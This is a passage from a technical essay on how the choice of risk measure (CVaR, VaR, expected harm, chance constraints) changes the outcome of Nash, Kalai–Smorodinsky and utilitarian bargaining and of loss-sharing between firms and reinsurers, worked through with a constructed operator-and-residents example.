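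*Probabilistic risk aversion for generalized rank-dependent functions* (2022) explains the variance the same way. Combining two losses reduces variability through diversification, while throwing a die to choose between two models increases it.

Whether CVaR suits a negotiation therefore depends on how the parties can compromise. CVaR helps if they can adjust settings continuously and harm is a convex function of those settings. If they have a short list of policies and can only compromise by drawing lots, a limit on probability or expected harm is easier to work with.

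### Bargaining without expected utility

Volij and Winter study bargaining under Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice, published in 1987. Expected utility can apply a curve to amounts but leaves probabilities unchanged. The dual theory does the reverse. If r is a random payoff between 0 and 1, its utility is

U(r) = ∫₀¹ g(Pr(r > x)) dx

where g is a continuous function that never decreases. A person is averse to risk in this theory if g is convex. In place of the independence axiom, the theory has an axiom about mixing payments that rise and fall together.

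CVaR is the special case where the payoff is 1 − L/M, with M the largest possible number of injuries, and g(p) is the larger of 0 and (p − α)/(1 − α). U then equals 1 − CVaR/M. With M = 200, policy B has a payoff of 1 with probability 98% and 0 otherwise, so for CVaR95 its U is g(0.98) = 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, which matches 1 − 80/200.

This justifies the curvature of −CVaR. The dual theory determines utility up to a change of unit and zero, as expected utility theory does, so Nash's invariance axiom still makes sense. The dual theory excludes −CVaR², for example, because utility has to be linear in payments.

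In Volij and Winter's model, the parties divide a sum of money and may also agree on lotteries over the division. The feasible set is convex because the parties can average payments, not because they can flip coins. Given two random divisions, they can rearrange them so that each party's payments in one rise and fall with its payments in the other, and then pay a weighted average of the two. Utility is linear in payments arranged this way. The argument applies only to something divisible, so it doesn't extend to a choice among three fixed policies.

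If both parties are risk-averse, Nash's rule gives each half of the money for certain, however risk-averse they are. A party that switched from CVaR90 to CVaR99 would therefore still get half, whereas under expected utility a party gets less if it is more risk-averse. If both parties are risk-seeking, they agree on a lottery for the whole sum, and a party that becomes more risk-seeking never gains utility and may lose some.

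The outcome changes if talks can collapse. Suppose a party that uses CVaR95 can settle now or hold out for £100, with a 1% risk of ending up with nothing. Holding out is worth g(0.99) × £100 = £80 to that party, compared with £99 to one that uses expected value. If the risk is 5%, holding out is worth nothing, because talks fail in all of the worst 5% of cases. The other side could exploit this by threatening to walk away.

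### Two versions of the Nash solution

Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson (1992) offered a bargaining solution that doesn't start from utilities. Grant and Kajii's *A cardinal characterization of the Rubinstein-Safra-Thomson axiomatic bargaining theory* describes the problem as a set of feasible alternatives, a disagreement outcome and the parties' preferences over lotteries. Volij and Winter state the condition for an agreement x to be a solution. If one party prefers a chance p of some alternative y, with disagreement otherwise, to having x for certain, the other party must weakly prefer the same chance of x to having y for certain. This means that a party is willing to risk disagreement to keep x whenever the other would take the same risk to replace it.

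Under expected utility, this condition gives Nash's rule. If both disagreement utilities are 0, the objection requires p × u₁(y) > u₁(x), and the reply requires p × u₂(x) ≥ u₂(y). Setting p just above u₁(x)/u₁(y) shows that u₁(x)u₂(x) must be at least u₁(y)u₂(y).

Under the dual theory, meeting the condition no longer maximises the product of utilities. Volij and Winter restore the product rule by replacing the chance p of an agreement with a fraction of the agreement, such as 80% of the money.

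Suppose one party values a gamble at its expected value, while a second party uses g(p) = p² and so values it at the average of the lower of two independent draws. The version with fractions splits the money equally, but the version with probabilities gives the first party two thirds, because the second party is more cautious and so less willing to risk a breakdown.

Volij and Winter connect each version to a game in which the parties take turns making offers. Fractions fit a game in which the parties lose by delaying, and probabilities fit one in which every rejection may end the talks. Parties that use CVaR therefore need to consider what pressures them to agree. According to Volij and Winter, the scarce experimental evidence mildly supported the idea that risk aversion is a disadvantage, but those experiments had a strict deadline, which resembles a risk of breakdown.

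### Lotteries that everyone accepts

Parties can look for any lottery that meets everyone's minimum standard, instead of maximising a product. Choo and colleagues give an example with three stakeholders and three options, each of which is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder. A lottery that picks the options with probabilities of 25%, 60% and 15% gives the stakeholders expected scores of 0.64, 0.725 and 0.32, just above their minimums of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3.

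Their algorithm finds such a lottery or proves that none exists. With n stakeholders, m options and scores in steps of size s, the number of yes-or-no questions it needs grows at most in proportion to n² + nm log(1/s). If the algorithm proves that no lottery is acceptable, the parties can stop searching and develop new options.

The method assumes expected utility, so each stakeholder's acceptable lotteries lie on one side of a flat boundary. Limits on the probability of harm and on expected harm fit this assumption. For a chance constraint, the score is the probability that no harm event occurs, and the minimum acceptable score is 1 − ε.

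A CVaR limit doesn't fit the algorithm. To learn one stakeholder's standard, the algorithm first checks whether the stakeholder accepts each option by itself. If so, it treats every lottery over those options as acceptable too. Residents with a CVaR95 limit of 50 injuries would accept a policy that causes 50 injuries for certain and another with a 2% chance of 125, but they would reject every lottery between the two. The algorithm would wrongly treat those lotteries as acceptable.

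### Vetoes that depend only on rankings

Dong and colleagues decide which options society should permit and leave the final choice to a later stage. They give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people approve of it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

The disapproval veto core is a proposed way to protect minorities. It lets a group of voters block an option if all its members disapprove of that option and all prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. A group with 30% of voters must prefer more than 70% of the menu. With ten options, its members would have to agree that at least eight are better.

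This rule uses only each voter's ranking and approvals, so curvature has no effect. Among outcomes that are certain, residents who count injuries would block the same ones as residents who square the count. The choice of measure still matters when it changes the ranking, as it does for A and B.

The rule also allows a continuous range of options, so lotteries can themselves be options. In that case, it requires each voter's utility to vary continuously. CVaR varies continuously if the possible harms are fixed, but a pass-or-fail utility jumps at the limit. Residents with a chance constraint could instead rank lotteries by the probability of harm and approve of those within the limit.

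### Adding utilities instead of multiplying them

Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that a group should treat risk as rationally as an individual does under expected utility theory. Such a group would never strictly prefer a coin flip to each of its possible results. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose two options give the parties utilities of (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), with a disagreement point of (0, 0). Without lotteries, both options are solutions, each with a utility product of 0.2. If lotteries are allowed, the only solution is a fair coin flip between the options, which gives each party an expected utility of 0.6 and has a product of 0.36.

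Peitler's first axiom is that an option chosen when lotteries are unavailable must remain among the best when they become available. The second is that any lottery between two equally good solutions must also be a solution. Together with Pareto optimality, invariance and weaker versions of symmetry and independence, these axioms lead to the relative utilitarian rule, which sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at that party's best available option, then maximises the sum. In the example, both options and every lottery between them give a sum of 1.2.

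Many people would object that flipping a coin for an indivisible good is fairer than giving it to one person outright. Peitler replies that the coin is attractive partly because people care about procedures, need a way to break ties or fear a biased arbitrator. To set these reasons aside, he imagines a randomising device that may destroy the good. An arbitrator following Nash's rule would use the device at any probability of destruction below 100%, while one following the relative utilitarian rule would not accept any such risk.

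The derivation assumes that each party's utility is linear in probabilities, so it doesn't cover residents who use −CVaR. They could still apply the rule, but the second axiom would fail. In the bargain with two equally good answers, each policy scores 1.8 and the even lottery between them scores 4.5/5 + 30/50 = 1.5, so a lottery between two solutions is not itself a solution. The first axiom still holds, because no lottery scores higher than the best single policy.

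Another drawback is that the scale depends on which policies are on the menu. Suppose one policy gives the operator a gain of 4 and the residents a gain of 50, while another gives them 5 and 42. The relative utilitarian rule selects the second, with a score of 1.84 against 1.80. Adding a third policy with gains of 10 and 5 halves the operator's scaled utility for the first two. The first policy then wins with 1.40, against 1.34 for the second and 1.10 for the third. An operator that proposes an extreme policy can therefore end up with a worse agreement. Without lotteries, Nash's rule selects the second policy from either menu.

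## One concern bargained under each encoding

In the running example, the operator and the residents bargain over a lottery that runs policy B with probability q and policy A otherwise. If the talks fail, policy D stays in force. Including D in the lottery would help neither side, because A is at least as safe as D and earns the operator more. The example is constructed, with numbers that make the differences between the measures easy to see.

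The operator earns 1 from A and 3 from B, so its gain over D is 1 + 2q. The lottery injures 20 people with probability 10% × (1 − q) and 200 people with probability 2% × q. The residents' gain is the reduction in measured harm compared with D:

| Residents' measure | Under D | Under the lottery | Residents' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 10 injuries | 0.12 | 0.10 − 0.08q | 0.02 + 0.08q |
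| Expected harm | 6 | 2 + 2q | 4 − 2q |
| CVaR95, q up to 0.625 | 92 | 20 + 72q | 72 − 72q |
| CVaR95, q above 0.625 | 92 | 40 + 40q | 52 − 40q |

CVaR95 has two rows because the contents of the tail change at q = 0.625. Below that value, accidents make up all of the worst 5% of cases, and the large accident accounts for 2q of those five percentage points. Above it, the chance of any accident is below 5%, so the tail also includes harmless cases.

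### Three Nash bargains

Nash's rule gives the q with the largest product of the two gains. If the residents measure the probability of at least 10 injuries, both gains rise with q, so the two sides agree on q = 1, which is B alone.

Under the other two measures, the residents lose as q rises. In the range that matters, their gain has the form k(z − q), where z is the value of q at which the gain would reach zero if it kept falling at the same rate. The product of the gains is then

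(1 + 2q) × k(z − q) = 2k(q + ½)(z − q)

This is a parabola that crosses zero at −½ and at z, so it peaks halfway between them, at q = (z − ½)/2. The constant k is only a choice of unit and has no effect.

- For expected harm, 4 − 2q = 2(2 − q), so z is 2 and q is 0.75.
- For CVaR95, 72 − 72q = 72(1 − q), so z is 1 and q is 0.25. The product there is 81. Above q = 0.625, where the second formula applies, it is never higher than 60.75.

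| Residents' measure | q | Operator's gain | Chance of 20 injuries | Chance of 200 injuries | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 10 injuries | 1 | 3 | 0% | 2% | 4 |
| Expected harm | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 3.5 |
| CVaR95 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 2.5 |

The chance of the large accident is four times as high in the first bargain as in the last, although all three start from the same wish to avoid injuries. Expected harm leads to a high q because B still gives the residents half the gain that A does, so moving towards B reduces their gain by only a small proportion. With CVaR95, the residents' gain falls so fast at first that it would reach zero by q = 1 if it kept falling at that rate.

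### Thresholds and tail shares

If the residents raise their threshold from 10 injuries to 100, their gain becomes 0.02 − 0.02q, because B does nothing about the large accident. Then z is 1 and the bargain is q = 0.25, the same as under CVaR95. Changing the threshold moves the bargained q from 1 to 0.25, a larger shift than changing the measure from expected harm to CVaR95 produces.

The share of cases that CVaR averages matters too:

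| Cases averaged | Nash bargain |
|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 0 |
| Worst 2% to 7% | 0.25 |
| Worst 10% | 0.65 |
| Worst 12% or more | 0.75 |

At a tail share of about 7.1%, two agreements have equal products and the solution jumps from 0.25 to 0.51. At 12% and above, the tail contains every accident D can cause, so CVaR is proportional to expected harm and gives the same bargain. Parties who adopt CVaR without discussing the tail share could therefore end up anywhere between A alone and the expected-harm bargain.

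Value-at-risk also produces a jump, because the lottery's VaR95 is 20 injuries until q reaches 0.625 and 0 from there on. The residents gain nothing below that point and don't care about q above it, so the operator gets B alone. The average of the two policies' VaR95s is 20(1 − q), which is lower than the lottery's VaR95 for small q and higher for large q. This illustrates a remark in *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) that VaR is neither convex nor concave when probabilities are mixed.

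### CVaR before or after the draw

The residents could also average the CVaR95 of A and B, which are 20 and 80, instead of calculating the CVaR95 of the lottery. Their gain is then 72 − 60q, z is 1.2 and the bargain is q = 0.35.

A lemma in Tselishchev's proof that CVaR is concave shows where the gap between 0.25 and 0.35 comes from. The worst 5% of a lottery's cases can contain more than 5% of one policy's runs and less than 5% of another's. At q = 0.25, they contain the worst 6% of A's runs and the worst 2% of B's:

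| | Share of that policy's runs | Chance of drawing the policy | Points in the lottery's tail | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 75% | 4.5 | 20 |
| B | 2% | 25% | 0.5 | 200 |

The CVaR95 of the lottery is (4.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 200)/5 = 38. Averaging the policies' own CVaR95 figures gives 35, because B's worst 5% includes three percentage points of harmless runs. B therefore looks less dangerous when risk is measured after the draw, and the residents concede more of it.

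### Other bargaining rules

The results also depend on the bargaining rule. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, published in 1975, gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. Peitler's relative utilitarian rule maximises the sum of these fractions. The operator's best gain is 3, and the residents' is 0.10 for the probability of at least 10 injuries, 4 for expected harm and 72 for CVaR95.

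| Residents' measure | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Sum of fractions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 10 injuries | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected harm | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1 |
| CVaR95 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Probability of at least 100 injuries | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |

In the first row, B is the best policy for both sides, so every sensible rule selects it.

With expected harm, Nash's rule gives the operator 83% of its best gain and the residents 62.5% of theirs. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both sides the same percentage, so q must satisfy (1 + 2q)/3 = (4 − 2q)/4. This gives q = 4/7, and each side gets 71%. With CVaR95, Nash's rule gives the residents 75% and the operator 50%, so equalising the percentages raises q, and each side gets 60%.

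The sum-of-fractions rule always selects a single policy here. Moving from A to B raises the operator's fraction by two thirds. The residents lose half of their best gain under expected harm, so the rule selects B, but they lose five sixths under CVaR95, so it selects A. A small difference between measures can therefore switch the agreement from one policy to the other under this rule, while it only shifts q a little under the other two.

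The measures fall in the same order under all three rules, with CVaR95 allowing the least of B. The gaps between them depend on the operator's benefits. If B earned the operator 1.5 instead of 3, Nash's rule would select A alone under both expected harm and CVaR95. If B earned 6, the rule would allow 0.9 of B under expected harm and 0.4 under CVaR95.

### Limits instead of penalties

Suppose the residents insist on a limit and care only whether the agreement meets it. Their utility is 1 if it does and 0 if not. These three limits all allow q up to 0.5:

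- The probability of at least 100 injuries is at most 1%, so 0.02q ≤ 0.01.
- Expected harm is at most 3, so 2 + 2q ≤ 3.
- CVaR95 is at most 56, so 20 + 72q ≤ 56.

D breaks all three, so with this pass-or-fail utility Nash's rule picks the option the operator likes best within the limit, which is q = 0.5 in every version of the bargain. The residents get only what their limit guarantees, and the operator gets all the remaining benefit.

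A limit helps the residents only if it is stricter than the agreement they could reach by bargaining over the measure itself. A limit of 3 on expected harm helps them, because the penalty bargain leads to 3.5 expected injuries. But a limit of 56 on CVaR95 leaves them worse off than the penalty bargain, which leads to a CVaR95 of 38.

### When the accident is twice as large

The three limits match only for accidents of the expected size. If the large accident injures 400 people instead of 200, D's harm rises too, because D can cause the same accident. Under the lottery, expected harm then becomes 2 + 6q, and CVaR95 becomes 20 + 152q as long as accidents fill the tail.

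| Residents' measure | Largest q within the limit, 200 injuries | Largest q within the limit, 400 injuries | Nash bargain without a limit, 200 injuries | Nash bargain without a limit, 400 injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 100 injuries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expected harm | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| CVaR95 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The chance constraint doesn't change because both sizes are above its threshold. The limit on expected harm tightens the most. Running B instead of A used to add 2 expected injuries and now adds 6, so the residents' allowance of one extra injury permits only a third as much of B. The increase in CVaR95 per unit of q slightly more than doubles, from 72 to 152.

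In the penalty form, however, the CVaR95 bargain doesn't change. The residents' gain rises from 72(1 − q) to 152(1 − q), but multiplying one side's gain by a constant doesn't affect the result of Nash's rule. The larger accident makes both B and D worse, so the residents also have more to lose if the talks fail. A measure that is sensitive to severity therefore doesn't guarantee a bargain that is sensitive to it. If the accident doubled under B but stayed at 200 injuries under D, CVaR95 would lead to A alone and expected harm to q = 0.08.

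### Matching one limit to another

Regulators face the same calibration problem when they replace one measure with another. Li and Wang proposed a multiplier called PELVE (probability equivalent level of VaR and expected shortfall) for the change from VaR to expected shortfall, or CVaR. *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (2022) describes it as the factor by which the tail probability must grow to leave the capital requirement unchanged. If VaR at a 1% tail equals expected shortfall at a 2.5% tail, the PELVE is 2.5. The Basel Committee's change from one to the other therefore leaves capital unchanged for a loss whose PELVE is 2.5. Other losses have different multipliers:

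| Distribution of losses | VaR99 | CVaR97.5 | PELVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.6 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.61 | 4.69 | 2.7 |
| Heavy tail, Pr(loss > x) = 1/x² | 10 | 12.6 | 4 |

A bank with the heavy tail needs about 26% more capital after the change.

For some policies, no multiplier converts a VaR limit into an equivalent CVaR limit. B's VaR95 is 0 injuries, but its average harm over all cases is 4, so its CVaR is above 0 at every tail share. B therefore meets a VaR95 limit of 0 but fails a CVaR limit of 0 at every confidence level.

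Insurers in the European Union still calculate their capital with VaR. In *PELVE from a regulatory perspective*, Laudagé and Sass (2025) ask how a regulator should choose one expected-shortfall level for many insurers when each has its own PELVE multiplier. The regulator could, for example, average the multipliers, use the smallest or largest, or minimise the squared changes in the insurers' reserves. When all insurers' capital followed the same family of distributions, the choice between averaging and minimising changes hardly mattered, and reserves stayed close to their old values. When some insurers had heavy tails and others light ones, the choice of method became significant, and using the smallest or largest multiplier required or allowed some insurers to change their reserves drastically.

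The three limits in the example fail for a similar reason. The residents matched them for one set of accident sizes, so they may no longer match when those sizes change.

### Choosing a measure for advantage

Residents who know how the bargain works may misstate which measure they use. Suppose they care only about expected harm. If they say so, q is 0.75 and their true gain is 2.5 expected injuries avoided. If they claim to use CVaR95, q falls to 0.25 and their true gain rises to 3.5. If they claim to use CVaR99, they get A alone and a gain of 4, the maximum. Across these three declarations, the operator's gain falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 1. The operator has a reason to argue that safety means a low probability of at least 10 injuries, because its gain would then be 3.

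Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, models this kind of behaviour as a game in which two parties choose the utility functions they declare and a bargaining rule then divides goods accordingly. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, summarises the results for parties whose rankings of goods are public knowledge. In these models, a party gains by appearing less averse to risk. Under Nash's rule, its best strategy is to declare the least concave utility that fits its ranking, whatever the other party does. With a single good to divide, both parties do this and each gets half.

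The residents gain by appearing more averse to disasters. If they claim that severity is the square of the number of injuries, their declared gain becomes 800 − 760q and the bargain moves from 0.75 to about 0.28. Squaring helps them here because A and B carry different chances of a disaster, and it makes B look almost as bad as D. It harmed them in the earlier machine example, where the number of injuries was certain.

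*The effect of decision weights in bargaining problems* distinguishes risk aversion due to the utility function from risk aversion due to how a person weights probabilities. In a large class of problems, a player benefits when the opponent has more utility-based aversion or less probability-based aversion. The paper shows this for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and reports no such regular pattern for Nash's rule. CVaR is probability-based, because it gives extra weight to the probabilities of the worst outcomes. The example fits this result, since the operator's gain under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule falls from 2.14 to 1.8 when the residents switch from expected harm to CVaR95.

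### A case where both sides choose

Anthropelos and Boonen (2019), in *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining*, let both parties choose the risk measure they declare. An insurer wants to pass a risk to a reinsurer for a premium. Each declares a weight γ between 0 and 1, and its measure is

(1 − γ) × expected loss + γ × CVaR99

In the example, the loss follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so this measure equals 1 + 4.61γ. The true weight γ is 2/3 for the insurer and 1/3 for the reinsurer. The risk costs the insurer 4.07 and the reinsurer 2.54, so transferring it to the reinsurer creates a gain of 1.54. The reinsurer has four fifths of the bargaining power, so if both declare their weights honestly, the premium is 3.76.

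If both parties declare strategically, then in every equilibrium that improves on no deal they declare the same weight, somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. The premium can then be anything from 2.54 to 4.07, and the original bargaining power no longer affects it. If one party declares first, it declares the other's true weight and takes the entire gain.

This behaviour wastes nothing, because the reinsurer still takes on the whole risk and only the premium changes. The operator and the residents have no premium to adjust, so declaring a different measure changes which accidents happen and can leave both sides worse off. Suppose the residents want to minimise the probability of at least 10 injuries but adopt CVaR95 because it sounds more cautious. The bargain then moves from q = 1 to q = 0.25, which halves the operator's gain and reduces the residents' gain from 10 percentage points to 4. Kıbrıs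 likewise warns that manipulated agreements can leave unused an option that both sides would prefer, although some equilibria have the same result as trade at market prices.

With pass-or-fail utilities, the residents still have a reason to declare a stricter limit than their true one, because the operator uses all the harm the limit allows. If they declare a limit of 2 on expected harm, they get A alone. If they declare 1.9, no lottery meets the limit, the talks fail and D causes 6 expected injuries. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) gives another example, in which a group allocates objects by lottery and each person values an object at either 1 or 0. Under Nash's rule, one person raises their utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by lying.

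### How much can a false measure gain?

*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) proves a limit on this danger. When voters divide a budget by Nash's rule, no group can more than double every member's utility by misreporting. The theorem requires concave utilities, so it doesn't cover a declared utility of −CVaR, which is convex in the probabilities of a lottery.

If both parties have true expected utilities and the residents' favourite agreement is no worse for the operator than no deal, the residents can at most double their gain from the honest Nash solution, whatever the parties declare. No small move from that solution can increase the product of the two gains, so a move towards the residents' favourite must reduce the operator's gain by at least as large a percentage as it increases theirs. The operator can lose at most 100% of its gain, so the residents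 can add at most 100% to theirs. In the example, they can increase their gain by at most 60%, from 2.5 to 4. That is still a large incentive to misreport, and the operator bears the loss.

An arbitrator could also test the parties' claims. In a game that Peitler designed for the relative utilitarian rule, each party proposes an option and states what fraction of each party's best gain it provides. If there are exactly two different proposals and their fractions have different totals, the one with the higher total goes to a vote. Any party can reject it and take a gamble instead. The fraction stated for that party is its chance of getting to choose any option, and otherwise there is no agreement. Suppose the operator claims that B gives the residents 80% of their best gain, measured in expected harm. They would reject B, because an 80% chance of A is worth 3.2 to them and B is worth 2. At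 the true figure of 50%, they would be indifferent.

The test relies on what the residents would actually choose, so falsely declaring CVaR99 wouldn't help them. But the game, like the rule, doesn't cover residents who sincerely use CVaR. Peitler also assumes that the parties know each other's utilities, and a real operator might not know how the residents feel about a rare disaster.

### Before or after the effects are known

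Once the parties can calculate the bargains, a debate about measures is also a debate about q. The operator knows that expected harm is worth 2.5 to it and CVaR95 only 1.5, so arguments about which measure best describes safety become hard to separate from arguments about money.

This is a reason to choose the measure before anyone knows which policies are available. The residents would have to decide whether they mind a disaster more than several small accidents with the same total harm, without knowing which answer would benefit them. The main objection is that they may choose badly. Here a threshold of 10 injuries, which sounds strict, leads to B alone and a 2% chance of 200 injuries, the highest chance of disaster in any of the bargains. Residents who saw that result would probably want to reconsider. The operator may also know roughly what its system can do, in which case only the residents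 would be choosing in ignorance.

A reasonable compromise is for the parties to test several measures on invented cases, some where the small accident matters most and others where the large one does. They can then fix the measure, its threshold or tail share, and whether CVaR applies before or after the draw, and only then look at the real policies. The parties can still choose strategically, but a measure chosen for its effect in one case may have unwelcome effects in the others.

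Laudagé and Sass's regulator chooses a method after seeing the effects, but it is a third party with a stated aim of limiting changes in reserves. Even so, its choice helps some insurers more than others when their tails differ. The regulator can also give insurers that managed their risks poorly less influence on the new level. An arbitrator between the operator and the residents would need a similarly explicit aim.

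No matter when the parties choose, they should also agree on what happens if the facts change. If the large accident turns out to injure 400 people, they could keep the limit of 3 on expected harm, which cuts q from 0.5 to 0.17 and so holds the operator to a stricter requirement. Or they could keep q at 0.5 and raise the limit to 5, which exposes the residents to more expected harm. For CVaR95, the second option means raising the limit from 56 to 96. If the agreement states only the original number, each side can claim that the parties meant the option it prefers.

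## Who carries the worst cases when parties divide a loss

The operator and the residents bargained over which accidents could happen, but companies often only have to decide who pays for a loss whose size and probability don't depend on their agreement. Published theorems compare the measures directly for this problem.

A division of the loss is efficient if no other division improves one party's position without worsening another's. For a class of measures that includes VaR and CVaR, this means that the sum of the parties' measured risks is as small as possible, a known result that *Counter-monotonic risk allocations and distortion risk measures* (2024) restates. By translation invariance, a payment of £1 changes each party's measured risk by exactly £1, so if another division had a smaller sum, the party that gained from it could compensate the other in cash and leave both better off.

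### Splitting the event

Suppose two firms are responsible for a loss of 200 that occurs with probability 8%, and each tolerates a 5% chance of losing anything. They can divide the event into two halves with a probability of 4% each, for example by whether the accident falls on an odd or even date. Each firm then bears the whole loss in one half.

| Division | VaR95 of each firm | CVaR95 of each firm | Expected loss of each firm |
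|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm bears all 200 in its half | 0 and 0 | 160 and 160 | 8 and 8 |
| Each firm always pays half | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 | 8 and 8 |
| One firm always pays everything | 200 and 0 | 200 and 0 | 16 and 0 |

Splitting the event reduces both VaR95 figures to 0, although the firms together still have an 8% chance of losing 200. By CVaR95, the split is the worst division in the table. Each firm has a 4% chance of losing 200, so its average loss over the worst 5% of cases is 160, for a total of 320. If each firm pays half, it loses 100 in all of its worst 5% of cases, and the total is only 200.

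Firms that use CVaR95 therefore have a reason to share the loss, but not necessarily equally. Their CVaR95 values add up to 200 under any division in fixed proportions, even if one firm pays everything. Expected losses add up to 16 however the firms divide the loss, so firms that use expected loss gain nothing by choosing one division over another.

### Why tolerances add up

Embrechts, Liu and Wang (2017), in *Quantile-based Risk Sharing*, solved the problem for any number of parties. If the parties use VaR, the smallest possible sum of their figures is the VaR of the whole loss at their combined tolerance. For two parties with tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ that add up to less than 100%, the reasoning is as follows:

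1. Whatever the division, the first party's share exceeds its VaR with a probability of at most ε₁, and the second party's share exceeds its VaR with a probability of at most ε₂.
2. The whole loss can exceed the sum of the two VaRs only if at least one share exceeds its own VaR. The probability of this is at most ε₁ + ε₂.
3. The sum of the two figures is therefore at least the VaR of the whole loss at tolerance ε₁ + ε₂.
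4. The parties can reach this minimum. The first pays the entire loss in the worst ε₁ of cases and has a VaR of 0. The second pays in all other cases, and its VaR is that of the whole loss at tolerance ε₁ + ε₂.

Two firms that each have a tolerance of 5% can thus keep any loss with a probability of up to 10% out of their measured risk, and ten firms can do so for a probability of up to 50%. Embrechts and colleagues call a share that doesn't raise its holder's measured risk a "free-lunch" risk. In their market model, the price of passing on such a loss is zero, because nobody will pay to get rid of a risk that isn't counted in their measure. They conclude that regulators who use VaR must restrict how firms divide their risks internally. Otherwise a company could split a loss among its subsidiaries and need less capital for the same total risk.

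According to *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023), three or more parties that use VaR can divide a loss efficiently only if their tolerances add up to less than 100%. For example, 20 firms with a tolerance of 5% each, or 100% in total, could agree to a bet in which one firm, picked at random, pays £1 million to each of the others. Every firm then gains £1 million with probability 95% and loses £19 million with probability 5%, so its VaR95 is a gain of £1 million. Raising the stakes improves every firm's VaR95 further, so no division is efficient.

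When each party measures its part of the loss by CVaR, the smallest possible sum of their figures is the CVaR of the whole loss at the largest tail share any party uses. A larger tail share never gives a higher CVaR, so recalculating every figure with the largest one can't raise the sum. By subadditivity, the recalculated sum is at least the CVaR of the whole loss. The sum reaches this minimum when the party with the largest tail share takes the whole loss. Suppose there is an 8% chance of losing 200, and one firm averages the worst 5% of cases while another averages the worst 10%. The first firm's CVaR for the whole loss is 200, and the second's is (8 × 200)/10 = 160. The second firm should therefore take the whole loss in return for a payment between 160 and 200.

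### Dependence on exact probabilities

Suppose the loss has a probability of 10% and the two firms divide the cases in which it occurs into halves, each with a probability of 5%. Each firm then has a VaR95 of 0. If the true probability is 10.2%, each half has a probability of 5.1% and each firm's VaR95 rises to 200. If the firms instead shared every loss equally, each firm's CVaR95 would be 100 at either probability.

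Embrechts and colleagues prove a general version for continuously distributed losses. If even one party uses VaR, a small error in the model can cause a jump in the total measured risk under every efficient division. If all parties use CVaR, at least one efficient division avoids such jumps for errors that are small on average.

Companies may also disagree about the probabilities. *Quantile-based risk sharing with heterogeneous beliefs* (Embrechts, Liu and colleagues, 2018) finds that if all parties use CVaR, the efficient divisions are those a competitive market would produce. If any of them use VaR, no prices balance the market.

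### When one firm uses VaR and another uses CVaR

Suppose each injury under policy D costs 1 in compensation, so that the loss is 20 with probability 10% and 200 with probability 2%. One firm uses VaR95 and another uses CVaR95. In the efficient division that Embrechts and colleagues construct, the VaR firm pays for the worst 5% of cases:

| Firm | Chance of paying 200 | Chance of paying 20 | Figure by its own measure | CVaR95 of its share |
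|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses VaR95 | 2% | 3% | 0 | 92 |
| Uses CVaR95 | 0% | 7% | 20 | 20 |

The VaR firm pays for every large accident, and the CVaR95 of its share is as high as that of the whole loss. Like the investor who met a VaR limit by leaving the worst states uninsured, the firm is exposed to the worst cases, but here a cautious party passes them to the firm, which ignores them.

Such a division gives the CVaR firm a bad incentive. The firm pays 20 after some small accidents and nothing after a large one, so it could gain by letting an accident get worse. In classic risk sharing, where the parties maximise concave expected utilities, all shares rise and fall together. Wang and Wei (2020), in *Characterizing optimal allocations in quantile-based risk sharing*, emphasise that efficient shares under VaR-type measures tend instead to be mutually exclusive.

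### What insurers and reinsurers bargain over

*Pricing in Reinsurance Bargaining with Comonotonic Additive Utility Functions* (Boonen, Tan and Zhuang, 2016) excludes reinsurance contracts with bad incentives by requiring that the reinsurer's payment never fall as the loss rises and never rise by more than the loss does. Without the first condition, an insurer that minimises its VaR would choose cover that drops to zero above some level of loss, and would then have a reason to under-report large losses.

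Under these rules, the VaR or CVaR of the whole loss is the sum of the figures for its two parts. The negotiation then separates into two questions:

- Efficiency determines which part of the loss the reinsurer covers. The premium has no effect on this, because it adds to one party's figure exactly what it subtracts from the other's.
- Bargaining power determines the premium. It can be anything from the reinsurer's measured risk for the part it takes over to the insurer's measured risk for the same part.

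According to Anthropelos and Boonen, the premium under Nash's rule with unequal bargaining power is the reinsurer's measured risk plus a fraction δ of the total gain, where δ is the reinsurer's share of the bargaining power.

Suppose the insurer has to pay the compensation under policy D and uses CVaR95, which gives 92. The first 20 of any loss accounts for 20 of this, and the part above 20 accounts for (2 × 180)/5 = 72. Only the reinsurer's measure changes in the following table, and both sides have equal bargaining power:

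| Reinsurer's measure | Part it takes over | Lowest premium it accepts | Highest premium the insurer accepts | Premium under Nash's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Everything | 6 | 92 | 49 |
| VaR95 | Everything above 20 | 0 | 72 | 36 |
| CVaR90 | Everything above 20 | 36 | 72 | 54 |
| CVaR95 | Nothing to gain | – | – | – |

The rules against bad incentives don't stop the worst cases from going to the party that uses VaR. A reinsurer that measures its risk by VaR95 would cover the large accidents without charging a premium, even though they cost 3.6 on average. In this example, it gets a premium above that average only because it has bargaining power.

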